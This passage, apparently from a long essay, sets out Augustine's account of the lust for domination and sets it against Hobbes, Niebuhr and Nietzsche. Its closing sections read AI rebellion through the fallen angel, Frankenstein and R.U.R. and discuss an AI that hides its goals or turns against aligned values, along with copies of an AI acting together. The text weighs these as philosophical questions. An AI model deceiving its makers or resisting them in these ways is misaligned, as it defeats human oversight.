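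From outside, the two kinds of rule can look alike. A father who stops his daughter from running into the road may shout as loudly as one who can't bear disobedience. But Augustine's writings contain several signs for telling them apart. The most obvious is who benefits, the same test he used in *The Literal Meaning of Genesis* to distinguish social love from selfish love.

Another sign is how a ruler feels about sharing power. In V.24 Augustine says that good emperors love their own kingdom less than the kingdom of heaven, where they aren't afraid to have partners. In the next chapter he praises the emperor Gratian, who made Theodosius his colleague because he wanted a faithful partnership more than excessive power. Romulus, by contrast, chose to rule alone.

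How a ruler punishes also shows his motives. The good emperor of *City of God* V.24 punishes when the government and defence of the state require it, not to satisfy his own hatred, and he pardons people in the hope that they will reform. Augustine also wants him to remember, when people flatter him, that he is only human. After Theodosius's soldiers massacred the people of Thessalonica, a bishop told the emperor that he had done wrong, and in V.26 Augustine admires him for doing public penance.

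We can also ask how a ruler would feel if he lost his position. Augustine writes in XIX.16 that masters ought to find commanding a heavier burden than servants find obeying. A ruler who feels this way should be relieved when others no longer need his authority. A mother who has raised her son to manage his own life may miss him when he leaves home, but she doesn't try to make him helpless again.

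Giles argues that we can't know whether a ruler wants God's approval, human glory or mastery, because only God knows people's hearts. That goes too far if it means that conduct tells us nothing, but a clever ruler can imitate most signs of good motives for a time, and may deceive himself about his own. Augustine gives subjects no means of removing a ruler who has the wrong motives. He relies on the ruler's conscience and on God, whose providence, he says in *City of God* V.19, allows even men like Nero to hold power.

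### Is all earthly rule corrupt?

Scholars disagree about how far Augustine's criticism of domination extends to government as such. Part of the difficulty is that he never discusses the origin of the state both directly and in detail, as Markus (1989) observes in *De civitate Dei, XIX, 14–15 and the origins of political authority*. Augustine's fullest remarks are in two chapters that are mainly about something else.

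In his book *Saeculum*, which includes that study as an appendix, the historian R. A. Markus argued that Augustine saw political authority as a response to sin rather than as part of human nature as God made it. Such authority still provides a limited good, because members of both cities need peace, food and courts of law. They can cooperate to get these while disagreeing about God, so on Markus's reading the state belongs to neither city and has no religious task of its own.

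The theologian John Milbank rejected this in *Theology and Social Theory* (1990). He thinks Augustine leaves no neutral ground between the two cities. In his reading, the peace of the earthly city is only a truce among competing wills, kept by force, and the church is the one true society. Milbank can appeal to XIX.21, where Augustine argues that there is no true justice where people don't give God his due, so pagan Rome was never a commonwealth by Cicero's definition.

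The theologian Oliver O'Donovan takes a position between these two in his work on Book XIX and in *The Desire of the Nations* (1996). Like Milbank, he denies that the state is neutral. But he thinks that government has a real, limited task under God, to judge wrongdoing, and that even a badly disordered society keeps some order worth having. In XIX.24 Augustine redefines a people as a multitude of rational beings who agree on what they love. By this definition Rome was a people, and peoples are better or worse according to what they love.

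Several passages suggest that Augustine saw more in government than domination. VoegelinView's *Augustine and the Problem of Power* brings many of them together. Augustine praises the Romans for eventually granting citizenship to all who belonged to the empire. In one letter he says that kings, judges, executioners and soldiers all have their uses, because they restrain the wicked and let good people live more quietly. He tells Christians that they too benefit from the order of "Babylon", his name for the earthly city, while they live in it. In V.19 he says that nothing could be more fortunate for human affairs than for truly devout people with a talent for governing to have power.

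But Markus's idea of a neutral state is hard to reconcile with the good emperor of V.24, who uses his power "for the greatest possible extension" of God's worship (in the version BibleMesh prints). O'Donovan's reading seems closest to the text because it allows for both the usefulness of earthly rule and this religious duty.

### Slavery as a penalty for sin

A critic may say that Augustine condemned domination in pagans and excused it in Christians, most plainly in the case of slavery. In XIX.15 he says that God gave human beings authority over animals and not over one another, and that the first righteous men were shepherds, not kings. He also says that nobody is a slave by nature, although Aristotle had said that some people are. Yet Augustine calls slavery God's just penalty for sin. He tells slaves whose masters won't free them to make their slavery "in some sort free" by serving from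 love instead of fear, until God brings all human power to an end.

One can say in Augustine's defence that a penalty for sin isn't necessarily something we should preserve. He thought death and disease also came from sin, and he didn't blame doctors for fighting them. Masters are sinners too, so owning a slave is no evidence of merit. In a late letter he protested against traders kidnapping free people in Africa and selling them overseas, and reported that members of his church had rescued about 120 captives.

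None of this answers the main charge against Augustine. He protested against the enslavement of free people but accepted lawful slavery, and he didn't teach that Christian masters had a duty to end it. If slavery resembles a disease, this omission is strange. His theory also doesn't explain why a penalty for everyone's sin should fall on some people and benefit others. It was possible to see further in his age. A generation earlier, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in Asia Minor, had attacked slave-owning outright and asked what price could buy a creature made in God's image.

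The omission also shows a weakness in the idea of *libido dominandi*. Augustine locates the evil of domination mainly in what the master wants. A kind master may feel no lust for power, but he can still sell his slave's children if he runs short of money. Philip Pettit and other modern republican philosophers would say that he dominates the slave simply by having that power. We can use Augustine's criteria to distinguish a kind master from a cruel one, but not to decide whether anyone should be a master.

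### The coercion of the Donatists

The Donatists were African Christians who had separated from the Catholic church early in the fourth century. They believed that its clergy's ordinations went back to bishops who had betrayed the faith under persecution. In Augustine's time they were numerous and had their own bishops, including one in Hippo. At first Augustine opposed force and wanted to win them over by argument. In 405 the emperor Honorius ordered them to unite with the Catholics, and later laws fined those who refused, exiled their clergy and took their churches.

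By about 408 Augustine had changed his mind. In a letter to Vincentius, a Donatist bishop, he explained that he had seen the laws work. His home town had once been entirely Donatist, but fear of the laws had made it Catholic, and many converts were now grateful. In another letter about ten years later, he appealed to Jesus's parable of a host who tells his servant to compel people to come to his banquet. He compared coercion to a doctor's treatment of a delirious patient, and said that the church persecuted people out of love.

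Augustine's support for using force against the Donatists is partly defensible. Armed bands of Donatists had beaten and blinded Catholic priests, so some of the force was protection against violence. Augustine also opposed killing Donatists. When some confessed to murdering one priest and mutilating another, he asked the official in charge not to execute them or inflict the same injuries in return. Few people with his influence would have made this request, which fits his rule that punishment should aim at reform and not revenge.

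But the laws also applied to Donatists who had hurt nobody. Augustine's evidence that the laws worked came largely from converts who would have faced penalties if they had said otherwise. He knew that a person can't believe against his will, but argued that fear could at least break old habits and make people listen to teaching. Fear can also make people pretend to believe, as he had worried before he changed his mind.

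Augustine's comparison with a doctor works only if the doctor is right about the illness. Augustine was certain he was right about the Donatists, so he believed he was giving them what they really needed and saw his own motives as good. The robber in XIX.12 also thought that his household needed one head and that he should be that head.

*City of God* XIX.12 suggests a fairer test, which is whether someone will accept for himself what he wants to impose on his equals. In the 360s, the emperor Julian let the Donatists take back their churches, and Catholics complained bitterly of the violence that followed. Augustine could reply that the cases were different because the Catholics belonged to the true church, but the Donatists also claimed to be the true church.

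## Insecurity, anxiety or nature: rival explanations of power-seeking

Augustine held that some people want mastery for its own sake and are at fault for wanting it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) thought most people seek power to stay safe. Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) thought people want power for its own sake, but he saw nothing wrong with that. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971) kept Augustine's idea of pride and tried to explain it as a result of anxiety.

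### Hobbes and the need for more

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after the English Civil War. In chapter 10, excerpted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Hobbes on Power*, he defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". By this definition, money and friends are power because they help people get other things.

In *Of the Difference of Manners* (Standard Ebooks), Hobbes attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He says people sometimes seek more power because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have, rather than because they hope for greater pleasure or can't be content with moderate power. A fisherman who is happy with one boat, for example, may still buy a second in case the first sinks.

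Hobbes also denies that there is any greatest good that could end desire. He thinks happiness consists in moving from one desired thing to the next. Augustine describes much the same restlessness, but unlike Hobbes he thinks something could end it. He begins the *Confessions* by telling God that our heart is restless until it rests in him.

Chapter 13 of Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of Man* explains how the desire for safety leads to war. People are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Their equal abilities give them equal hopes, and when two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies. A man who plants a good field must expect others to band together and take it, and whoever takes it will be in the same danger. The most reasonable way to be safe is therefore to strike first and keep mastering other people until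 nobody could be a threat.

In Hobbes's account, people can fight without being proud. Two farmers who would both rather stay at home may still fight, because neither can be sure what the other will do. Hobbes doesn't blame them. He says human passions are "in themselves no Sin", and that nothing is unjust where no common power exists to make laws. He thinks kings always live like this with one another, with their guns pointing across their frontiers.

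### The people who enjoy conquest

In the same chapter, Hobbes admits that fear doesn't explain every conquest. Some people take pleasure in contemplating their own power, and pursue conquest "farther than their security requires". They force people who would gladly live within modest bounds to expand too, because defence alone can't protect them for long. Suppose one farmer in twenty enjoys conquest and nobody knows which one. The other nineteen must arm themselves against him, so each looks dangerous to the rest. Competition for land could cause the same distrust without him, but his presence gives the others a much better reason to be afraid.

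Hobbes's theory explains why the nineteen who want safety seek power, but not why the twentieth, who enjoys contemplating his own power, seeks it. His enjoyment is very close to what Augustine describes in the fallen angels. Being safe doesn't stop such people from wanting power. Hobbes writes in chapter 11 that when kings have secured themselves by laws at home and wars abroad, a new desire follows. Some want fame from new conquests, some want ease and pleasure, and others want to be admired for their skill in some art, as Nero did.

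Augustine's account is useful here because it describes the people everyone else fears, and Hobbes also calls their fault pride. Chapter 15 of *Leviathan* sets out laws of nature, which for Hobbes are rules that reason recommends for the sake of peace. One of them requires each person to acknowledge others as equals by nature, and Hobbes calls breaking it pride. Augustine had said that pride abhors equality. Hobbes took his title from a monster in the book of Job that God calls king of the proud, because he thought human pride made a powerful government necessary.

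Hobbes argues in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* that the laws of nature always bind a person's conscience, but bind his conduct only when he can keep them safely. Someone who is safe and still breaks them is seeking war. So Hobbes excuses conquest only while the conqueror has something to fear. But he objects to pride because it endangers peace, whereas Augustine would object to it even in a ruler too strong for anyone to threaten.

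### Niebuhr on anxiety

Niebuhr set out his account of pride in the first volume of *The Nature and Destiny of Man* (1941). He didn't think power was bad in itself, since nothing can live without some of it. Christianity Today's *Reinhold Niebuhr’s Concept of Power* (1962) quotes his line "All life is an expression of power".

Patterson, in *Man the Sinner*, explains how Niebuhr connects anxiety to sin. Human beings are part of nature, but they can also stand back from it, imagine the future and foresee their own deaths. A dog is afraid when something threatens it, but a person in no danger may lie awake worrying about next year. Niebuhr compares the human condition to a sailor climbing a mast, with the crow's nest above and the waves below. The sailor is anxious both about reaching the top and about falling.

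This anxiety isn't a sin, and Niebuhr thinks people do their most creative work because of it. It becomes an occasion for sin when they try to make themselves secure instead of trusting God. Some try to escape their freedom by losing themselves in pleasure, which Niebuhr calls sensuality. Others deny their limits, which he calls pride.

The most relevant kind of pride here is pride of power, which Providence's *Reinhold Niebuhr and the First Image* (2021) describes as an attempt to achieve self-sufficiency and security through domination. Patterson points out that some people with this pride believe they are already self-sufficient and don't notice their insecurity, while others feel it acutely and seek more power to get rid of it. But Niebuhr argues in *Beyond Tragedy* that people who take the law into their own hands to establish themselves only become less secure. For example, a king who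 conquers a province to protect his border then has a longer border to defend and resentful subjects behind it.

Hobbes thought insecurity came from other people, so a strong government could remove most of it. Niebuhr thought it came from being mortal and knowing it, which no government or army can change.

#### An angel with nothing to fear

Augustine's devil was an angel who had no body and couldn't die, so Niebuhr's explanation of pride doesn't fit him. Anxiety about losing his happiness couldn't explain his fall either, because in Augustine's later view the faithful angels began with no more assurance than he had that their happiness would last.

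Niebuhr knew that anxiety alone couldn't account for sin. He said that people sin inevitably but not necessarily, meaning that everyone sins although nothing in human nature requires it. To explain how this happens, he turned to the devil, who he believed fell before any human did. Time's *Faith for a Lenten Age* quotes him as writing that the devil "sought to lift himself above his measure", and that being finite and free wouldn't lead people to sin "if sin were not already introduced into the situation".

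Patterson says that Niebuhr meant the devil as a symbol of a temptation that comes before any human act, but this leaves the origin of sin unexplained. If a real angel fell, human anxiety didn't prompt him, and we still have to answer Augustine's question about the first evil will. If the devil is only a symbol, we still don't know why anxious people so regularly choose pride when they could trust God. Patterson finds that unbelief underlies all the other sins in Niebuhr's account, but refusing to trust God is already a sin, so it can't explain how sin began.

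*Niebuhr on Human Nature* gives a different order, in which pride leads to insecurity, and insecurity to the will to power. This is closer to Augustine's view that a creature that leaves God gives up what sustained it. Patterson's account is compatible with both orders, because he says that people's anxiety becomes boundless once they have rejected their dependence on God. For example, a man too proud to ask for help has more to fear, and his fear makes him cling harder to his position.

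Patterson also reports an objection from the psychologist Carl Rogers, who said that most of the troubled people he had treated over thirty years despised themselves. This is close to Saiving's complaint about theologians who see pride everywhere. Patterson suggests that Niebuhr might have called such self-contempt a disguised form of pride. That reply would make Niebuhr's theory very hard to test, since both self-love and self-hatred would count in its favour. His theory can still explain better than Augustine's why a bully who secretly thinks he is worthless seeks power.

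### Nietzsche and the will to power

In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche warns against treating self-preservation as the basic drive of living things. He says that a living thing wants above all to use its strength, and that it often survives as a result. This easily explains why a climber would risk her life on a cliff when an easy path leads to the same summit, which is hard to explain on Hobbes's theory.

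Nietzsche planned a large work on the will to power but never finished it. According to the translator's preface on Project Gutenberg, he meant to show that this will was "the prime motor of all living organisms" and to trace it through religion, art, morality and politics. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he offers the most sweeping version of this idea only as a hypothesis.

Nietzsche means more by power than command over others. He suggests in section 51 that rulers have bowed to saints because they recognised a strength of will like their own in the saints' self-mastery. But he also writes in section 259 that life itself consists in appropriating and overpowering what is weaker, and that exploitation belongs to every living thing, not just to corrupt societies.

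*On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) tries to explain why people came to think the desire to dominate was evil. Nietzsche imagines lambs who resent the birds of prey that carry them off. The lambs call the birds evil, and call themselves good because they are as unlike birds of prey as possible. Nietzsche finds their resentment natural but thinks it gives them no grounds for blaming the birds. To blame the strong, he argues, the weak have to imagine that the strong have a free will and could choose to hold back their strength. The weak then present their own weakness as virtue, calling their inability to take revenge forgiveness and their timidity humility.

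Nietzsche attacks the foundations of Augustine's account. Augustine's example of the two men who feel the same temptation works only if each man's will could have either yielded or resisted. Nietzsche thinks that no such will exists, and that people invented the idea so that they could blame one another.

#### What Augustine could answer

Augustine would have to concede that people use the language of love and humility to get power, since he called the coercion of the Donatists love. But humility hasn't always served the weak. Augustine's advice to slaves to serve willingly suited their masters. Someone's motive for holding a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. A woman whose house has just been burgled has a strong motive for thinking, correctly, that theft is wrong.

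A better reply starts by agreeing with Nietzsche that power is a real good and that people naturally want it. Augustine can then question whether the conqueror is as independent as he looks. Nietzsche admires a noble type who decides for himself what is valuable and doesn't need anyone's approval. But such a man depends on his opponents, because he wants something to overcome. He also treats himself as his own source, though he didn't give himself his strength or talents, or invent the language in which he gives orders.

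Nietzsche could accept most of this. In section 21 of *Beyond Good and Evil* he ridicules the idea that anything could cause itself, comparing it to pulling oneself out of a swamp by one's own hair. But he doesn't think dependence puts anyone under an obligation, and he regards a need for resistance as a sign of health. For his reply to show that the conqueror is at fault, Augustine must assume that a good God gave human beings a nature with its own proper end, because only then can a man become worse as his power grows. He must also assume that people can refuse their impulses. Readers who reject these assumptions may agree that the conqueror is less independent than he thinks and still see no reason he should stop.

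### A secure ruler and a harmless neighbour

Suppose a king rules a large, rich country beside a small republic with almost no army and no powerful allies. He is preparing to annex the republic, saying that he needs a safe border and the use of its harbour. Before he marches, he might receive any of three offers. Other states might offer to guarantee his safety. The republic might propose a joint council in which each country has an equal say, or it might offer to sign a border treaty and let him use the harbour.

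| | Safety guaranteed | Equal partnership | Stated demands met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes, if the king is afraid | He stops, provided he trusts the guarantee | He accepts if it keeps him safe | He stops until a new danger appears |
| Hobbes, if the king enjoys conquest | He annexes anyway | He refuses | He makes new demands |
| Niebuhr | He may feel relief, but it doesn't last | He refuses unless he can bear to depend on a partner | He worries about losing what he has gained |
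| Nietzsche | He acts anyway, since safety was not his aim | He refuses a weaker partner but may accept an equal | He looks for something else to overcome |
| Augustine, if the king lusts for domination | He annexes anyway | He refuses, because he wants no equals | He makes new demands |

The guarantee is an imperfect test of whether the king is afraid, because it can't rule out every future danger. A follower of Hobbes can always say that the republic might arm itself in fifty years, and then no annexation could count against the theory. It would be fairer to decide in advance how much safety is enough, perhaps by asking the king's own generals. If he annexes the republic after they tell him that the border is safe and the annexation would only stretch his army, he probably isn't acting out of fear. Niebuhr's theory has a similar weakness, because his two forms of pride cover both a king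 who feels insecure and one who doesn't.

Offering the king a partnership is a better test of whether he wants to be above others. Augustine applied a version of this test to Rome. In a passage that VoegelinView quotes, he says it would have been better if the Romans had brought other peoples under their law by peaceful agreement, but then they would have had none of the glory of conquest. So a king who refuses a partnership may want glory rather than mastery. To find out, the republic could offer him glory as well, with statues and a public festival honouring him as a peacemaker. A king who loved glory might accept, but one who wanted obedience would not.

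Nietzsche would expect the king to turn down the partnership for another reason, which is that the republic is not his equal in strength. Nietzsche says in section 259 that treating another's will as equal to one's own can be good manners, but only between people who really are similar in strength and values.

If the king gets the treaty and the harbour and then asks for something else, he may have been lying about what he wanted. How he treats the harbour is better evidence, because if he lets it silt up, he probably never needed it.

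Augustine and Nietzsche predict nearly the same responses to these offers, but they disagree about what else might satisfy the king. Nietzsche writes in the *Genealogy* that a community can become strong enough to let those who harm it go unpunished, and he calls mercy the privilege of the most powerful. A strong enough king might therefore find a helpless republic not worth conquering, and found a university or write an epic instead. Augustine would expect him to bring the same pride to the university unless he came to love something more than his own power.

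None of these thinkers believes that every secure ruler will annex his neighbours, so the case can help explain only the rulers who do.

### The account without God

Much of Augustine's psychology doesn't depend on belief in God. An atheist can agree that some people want mastery for its own sake, that safety doesn't satisfy them, and that the desire can take over their lives. An atheist can also accept his distinction between common and private goods. The king and the republic could both enjoy peace without either having less of it, but they can't both be supreme.

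Someone who accepts this much has reason to doubt that better knowledge will cure every evil. Giles contrasts Augustine with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who treats ignorance as the basic human problem and expects reason and good institutions to keep improving people's lives. Giles replies that greater knowledge and wealth may only have turned humanity into "a race of more ingenious devils". This is too gloomy if it means that institutions don't help, because a court or a free press can stop a king whose motives haven't changed. But the king in the example doesn't lack information, since his generals have told him that the republic is harmless.

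An atheist can accept part of Augustine's idea that proud people treat themselves as their own source. No one creates himself, whether or not God exists. The king owes his life to his parents and his victories to his soldiers, and he is wrong if he thinks otherwise. But Augustine also considers such a king ungrateful to the God who made him and disobedient to the God he ought to serve, and those charges depend on God's existence.

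Other parts of the account depend on God. Without a highest good, the king's critics have no fixed order of goods by which to say that he loves power too much. They can still rank goods, but they have to defend the ranking in some other way. They also can't say that his being contracts as he turns towards himself, that his restlessness would end if he turned to God, or that his pride goes back to the fall of an angel.

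The hardest part to replace is Augustine's reason for treating the king and the republic's citizens as equals. He believed they were equal because one God had made them and ruled them all. Hobbes bases equality on the fact that even weak people can be dangerous, which needs no theology, but the republic's citizens can hardly threaten the king. To say that the king wrongs the citizens, a secular critic needs some other ground for equality, such as Immanuel Kant's principle that every person has a dignity that forbids others to treat him merely as a means.

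## AI rebellion told as the fall of an angel

Writers have often used the story of the fallen angel to explain why an artificial creature might turn on the people who made it. In both stories, a maker creates a being of great ability and gives it a role, and the being rebels. But in Augustine's version the maker is God, who is perfectly good, so the angel takes all the blame. Human makers can be at fault, so writers who borrow the story have to decide whether to blame the creature or its makers.

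### The angel with a grievance

The fallen angel that English readers know best is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667). In Book I, he lies in hell after losing a war against God and explains why he fought it. He cites his "high disdain, from sence of injur’d merit", meaning that he thinks he deserved better. If he were right, we could understand his revolt without mentioning pride, as we understand a colonel who mutinies when the king promotes an incompetent nephew over him.

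In Book V of *Paradise Lost*, Satan's grievance begins when God announces that his Son will rule the angels. Augustine's devil had no such provocation, because Augustine thought only someone already proud could envy a rival. Milton is closer to Augustine than the plot suggests, since he says that pride made the ceremony unbearable to Satan. Two-thirds of the angels watched it and stayed loyal. When one of them, Abdiel, reminds Satan that God made him, Satan replies that the angels raised themselves by their own power. He argues that he can't remember a time before he existed, which is weak evidence because nobody remembers being born. Satan's claim is pride as Augustine defines it, a creature treating itself as its own source.

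In Book IV of *Paradise Lost*, Satan, alone, drops his grievance and admits that God's service was not hard. He wonders whether he would have stayed loyal if God had made him a lesser angel with less to hope for, then reflects that some other great angel might have rebelled and drawn him in. But he concedes that other angels just as great did not fall, and that he had the same free will and power to stand. Augustine similarly argues that the angels' nature can't explain why only some of them fell.

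Satan's motive is therefore the one Augustine described, and the grievance is the explanation he gives to others. Many readers have still preferred the version in Book I of *Paradise Lost*. William Blake thought Milton had taken the devil's side without knowing it, and it is easy to admire a defeated rebel who boasts of his "unconquerable Will".

### The creature who says misery made him wicked

The epigraph to *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) comes from *Paradise Lost*, but the speaker is Adam, who asks God whether he ever requested to be made. In the novel, a student, Victor Frankenstein, builds a living creature from parts of dead bodies, finds him hideous and abandons him. The creature teaches himself to read, finds *Paradise Lost* and takes it for true history. When he meets Victor again, he says he ought to have been Victor's Adam but is more like the fallen angel, driven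 from joy although he had done nothing wrong. He says he was good until misery made him a fiend, and he promises to be virtuous again if Victor makes him happy.

Frankenstein's creature compares himself to the fallen angel, but by his own account he was miserable before he did wrong. Augustine's angel lacked nothing he needed and became miserable only after he sinned. The creature secretly gathers firewood for a poor family, and the son beats him when he shows himself. He pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and her companion shoots him. He commits his first murder, strangling Victor's little brother, only after all this.

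Augustine would deny that misery is the root of these crimes. He would ask us to imagine a second creature, just as lonely and badly treated, who lets the child go. If such a creature is possible, misery alone doesn't explain the murder. He would also point out that the creature exults over the body because he has found that he too can cause desolation.

In Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature at first wants company rather than power. He offers to live in the wilds of South America, far from any human being, with the companion he wants Victor to make. His most domineering words come after Victor has promised him this companion and then torn her apart half-made. "You are my creator, but I am your master", he tells Victor, and orders him to obey. He settles for being feared only when he has lost all hope of company.

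*Frankenstein* supports the creature's account better than Augustine's reply allows. Augustine chose an angel as his example because no cruel parent or bad company could explain what an angel did. Shelley gives her creature explanations of this kind and adds a negligent maker. The creature is still guilty of the child's death, and says at the end that he loathes himself for his crimes. But Victor's desertion helped cause those crimes, so they aren't a first sin in Augustine's sense, and Augustine could not clear Victor of blame as he clears God.

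### The robot who wants to be master

The word "robot" came into English through Čapek's *R. U. R.* (1920), a play about a factory that makes artificial workers by the million and sells them as labourers and soldiers. In the English stage version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an unusually intelligent robot named Radius refuses to work, saying he doesn't want a master because he knows everything for himself. When Helena, the manager's wife, offers to have him put in charge of other robots, he answers, "I want to be master over people". The stage direction for this line is "Head up. Pride."

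Radius first claims to need nobody and then demands to rule, just as Augustine has pride give rise to the desire to dominate. He also complains that humans are weaker and less skilful than robots and "do nothing but talk". This grievance doesn't explain his demand, since he could stop working for humans without ruling them. He turns down authority over robots because he wants power over the people who used to command him.

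When the robots besiege the factory in Čapek's play, the people inside argue about whose fault it is. Dr Gall, a scientist, admits that he secretly changed a few hundred robots, mainly by making them more irritable. Helena had asked him to, because she hoped that robots with souls would hate people less. Busman, who keeps the accounts, works out that Gall changed about one robot in a million, and blames the sheer number of robots made to meet customers' demand. Hallemeier blames only the robots. Alquist, a builder, blames everyone in the room for putting profit and progress first.

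Domin, the manager, regrets nothing. He says he wanted all of humanity to become an aristocracy served by "millions of mechanical slaves". Even after hearing of the revolt, he planned to build a factory in every country and make robots of different colours and languages, so that they would hate one another and leave people alone. In the epilogue Alquist, the last human alive, asks why the robots killed everyone else. Radius, who had read in the library where Helena put him, tells Alquist to "read history" and says that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings".

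So Radius has the motive Augustine describes, but he learned it from people. Augustine might say that a bad example works only on someone who consents to it, as he says of the angels who followed the devil. But he could also say that the angels who fell had the same nature as those who did not, whereas Gall built Radius differently from the ordinary robots. The obvious place to look for the cause is therefore the way the factory made him.

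Victory does the robots little good. In a year they dig up a billion tons of coal and keep nine million spindles running, until they have no room for what they have made. They are dying out, and they can't make more robots because Helena burned the formula.

### An aligned system that steals pears

An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct fit what its designers or humanity intend or value. Most fears about rebellious AI are fears that alignment will fail, perhaps because engineers train a system towards the wrong goal, or because it hides its real goals until it is strong enough to act on them. One recent argument, inspired by Augustine's theft of the pears, is that even a fully aligned system might destroy us.

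In this argument, the engineers have succeeded completely. Their system accepts correction, deceives nobody and doesn't hoard resources. It may even love the good for its own sake. But a sufficiently capable mind can also think about its values, so it can test, resent and reject them. As a boy, Augustine stole pears knowing that theft was wrong, and on this reading he stole them because it was wrong. A dog that steals a pear only wants the pear, whereas choosing against the good because it is good takes a mind that knows what good is. Giving the system better values or more understanding would therefore not remove the danger. Since nobody can show that such a choice is impossible, perhaps nobody should build a system powerful enough to kill everyone if it chose this way.

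An obvious objection is that a system that chose against its values was never aligned. The argument's proponent replies that this makes alignment untestable, since we would call a system aligned until it misbehaved and then decide that it never had been. That is a fair reply, but the proponent admits that no evidence could refute the argument either, because nothing we learn about an agent's values could rule out its choosing against them. The proponent also grants that present systems lack this kind of agency, and that the choice may require a soul, a body or something else that no machine will ever have.

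The argument relies on Augustine's first account of the pear theft, where he says he loved the wrong itself, and leaves out the freedom and approval he later decides he was after. Mann's reading, that Augustine meant the theft to remain senseless, gives the argument more support. In any case, the young Augustine is a poor model for an aligned system, since Augustine thought everyone born after Adam has disordered desires from the start.

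The first angel would have been a better example, because he had no disordered desires at first. He came to love his own power too much, though it was a real good. An aligned system might similarly come to value its own competence or independence above everything. This would be just as dangerous but less mysterious, since we could say what the system wanted.

The argument also suggests that agency itself may be the problem when combined with enough intelligence. Augustine would disagree, because he doesn't think a free will must always be able to turn bad. At the end of the *City of God*, he writes that the saints in heaven will be unable to sin and will be freer for it.

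Such a choice may be possible without being likely. Augustine thinks the angels who stayed loyal could also have fallen. Any airline pilot could deliberately crash, yet we board planes because pilots have training, records and a colleague in the cockpit. A system that could kill everyone should meet a much higher standard than a pilot. But we can't use this argument to set that standard, because it implies that no evidence about the system's values could be enough.

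Augustine says he would not have stolen the pears alone, and the proponent suggests that many copies of an AI system working together might do what a single copy would not. Researchers can test this part of the comparison by giving the same task to one copy and to a hundred working together.

### Possession instead of rebellion

In *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, Jagannathan (2025) also draws on the rebel angels but doesn't compare AI to them. He repeats Aquinas's account of why they rebelled, but he doesn't attribute that motive, or any other, to an AI system. The essay grew out of an undergraduate philosophy seminar on angels and demons and follows his earlier *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence* (2024).

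Jagannathan is more interested in what demons do to people. According to Aquinas, they can act on us through matter, by moving our bodies or putting images into our minds. Jagannathan finds the second power more disturbing, because people who act on a false vision make their own choice, but another mind has supplied what they think they see. He believes that smartphones and AI-generated text now make us vulnerable in a similar way, because we rely on them for our picture of the world. He sees a "faux-intelligence" made of poorly digested human thoughts in place of the hostile spirit of the old stories, and he blames the technology companies that profit from capturing people's attention.

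This comparison doesn't require machines to have wills, because a false picture can mislead people whether or not anything intends it to. But possession is a poor model for a system that acts on its own, and Jagannathan says little about the danger of such systems. He finds the alignment problem interesting "as a fan of science fiction" and thinks the more mundane disruption is bad enough.

### Leo XIV and the human heart

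Pope Leo XIV, a member of the Augustinian order, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later (Catholic World Report, *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026).

In paragraph 99, Leo says AI has no moral conscience. If he is right, an AI system can do great harm, but it can't rebel as the angel did, by acting against a good it recognised. Leo considers technology neither evil in itself nor neutral. Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* quotes him as saying that it "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate, and use it". On this view, investors and officials share responsibility with engineers and users.

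Paragraph 107 says that alignment is not enough if a few people decide the morality. Suppose a company trains a system to follow a moral code, and the system follows it perfectly. If half the world then relies on the system for advice, schooling and news, the dozen people who wrote the code have great power over everyone else. The engineers have solved alignment as they understood it, but the result could resemble the peace in the household of Augustine's robber, which was orderly because everyone obeyed one man.

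Leo's objection would hold even if the dozen people who wrote the code were humble and generous, because they would still be deciding for everyone else. Here he goes further than Augustine, who judged rulers mainly by what they wanted and so had little to say against a kind slave-owner.

In paragraph 110, Leo calls for disarming AI. Only people can do this, since a system without a conscience can't decide to give up a weapon. In paragraph 130, he quotes Augustine on the two loves that made the two cities. According to Catholic Herald's *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical*, he adds that these loves "continue to contend for dominance in our hearts today".

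Leo therefore locates the disorder in human beings. Only beings that can love belong to Augustine's two cities, so a machine without a conscience belongs to neither, though members of either city may build or use one. Because the cities are mixed together, both AI companies and their critics may include proud and humble people.

### How pride might get into a machine

In *The Image and the Idol*, published in Church Life Journal, the theologian Jordan Wales discusses how a fault in people could reach what they build. He starts from Augustine's remark in *City of God* XI.16 that people often pay more for a horse than for a servant, because they value things by what they need or enjoy. Wales calls this habit pride when someone extends it to everything, treating the whole world as an instrument of his own desires. Augustine doesn't mention pride in that passage, but the connection is reasonable,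 because someone who wants to be his own end has to treat everything else as a means.

Wales thinks a tool becomes an idol when people treat what it can handle as all there is. For example, Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story, ignored whatever money couldn't buy. The makers of an AI system may do something similar when they choose which facts to record as training data, and so may its users when they treat its output as the truth about a person. Wales concludes that a trained network carries only its designers' will into the world.

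One of his examples is software that hospitals used to predict which patients would need extra care. It repeatedly gave Black patients lower priority than white patients who were just as ill. The software used past spending as a sign of illness, but many Black patients had spent less because they had less access to care. The designers need not have wanted this result, so it is too strong to say that the software carried only their will. Wales could answer that they wanted a convenient number and used it to measure illness, but that looks more like the carelessness that MacDonald attributed to the first angel than like a craving for exaltation. Augustine said that not everything people do wrongly is done proudly.

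Wales's better example is PredPol, a program police use to predict where crime will occur. Officers who go to a predicted hot spot looking for offences will find some they would otherwise have missed. Those offences add to the area's crime record, so the program sends more officers there. The police may think they are discovering facts about a neighbourhood that they are partly producing. Wales wants officers to arrive intending to serve the residents. That could change how they treat the people they meet, but the program would still need better data.

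### Does intelligence tend towards goodness?

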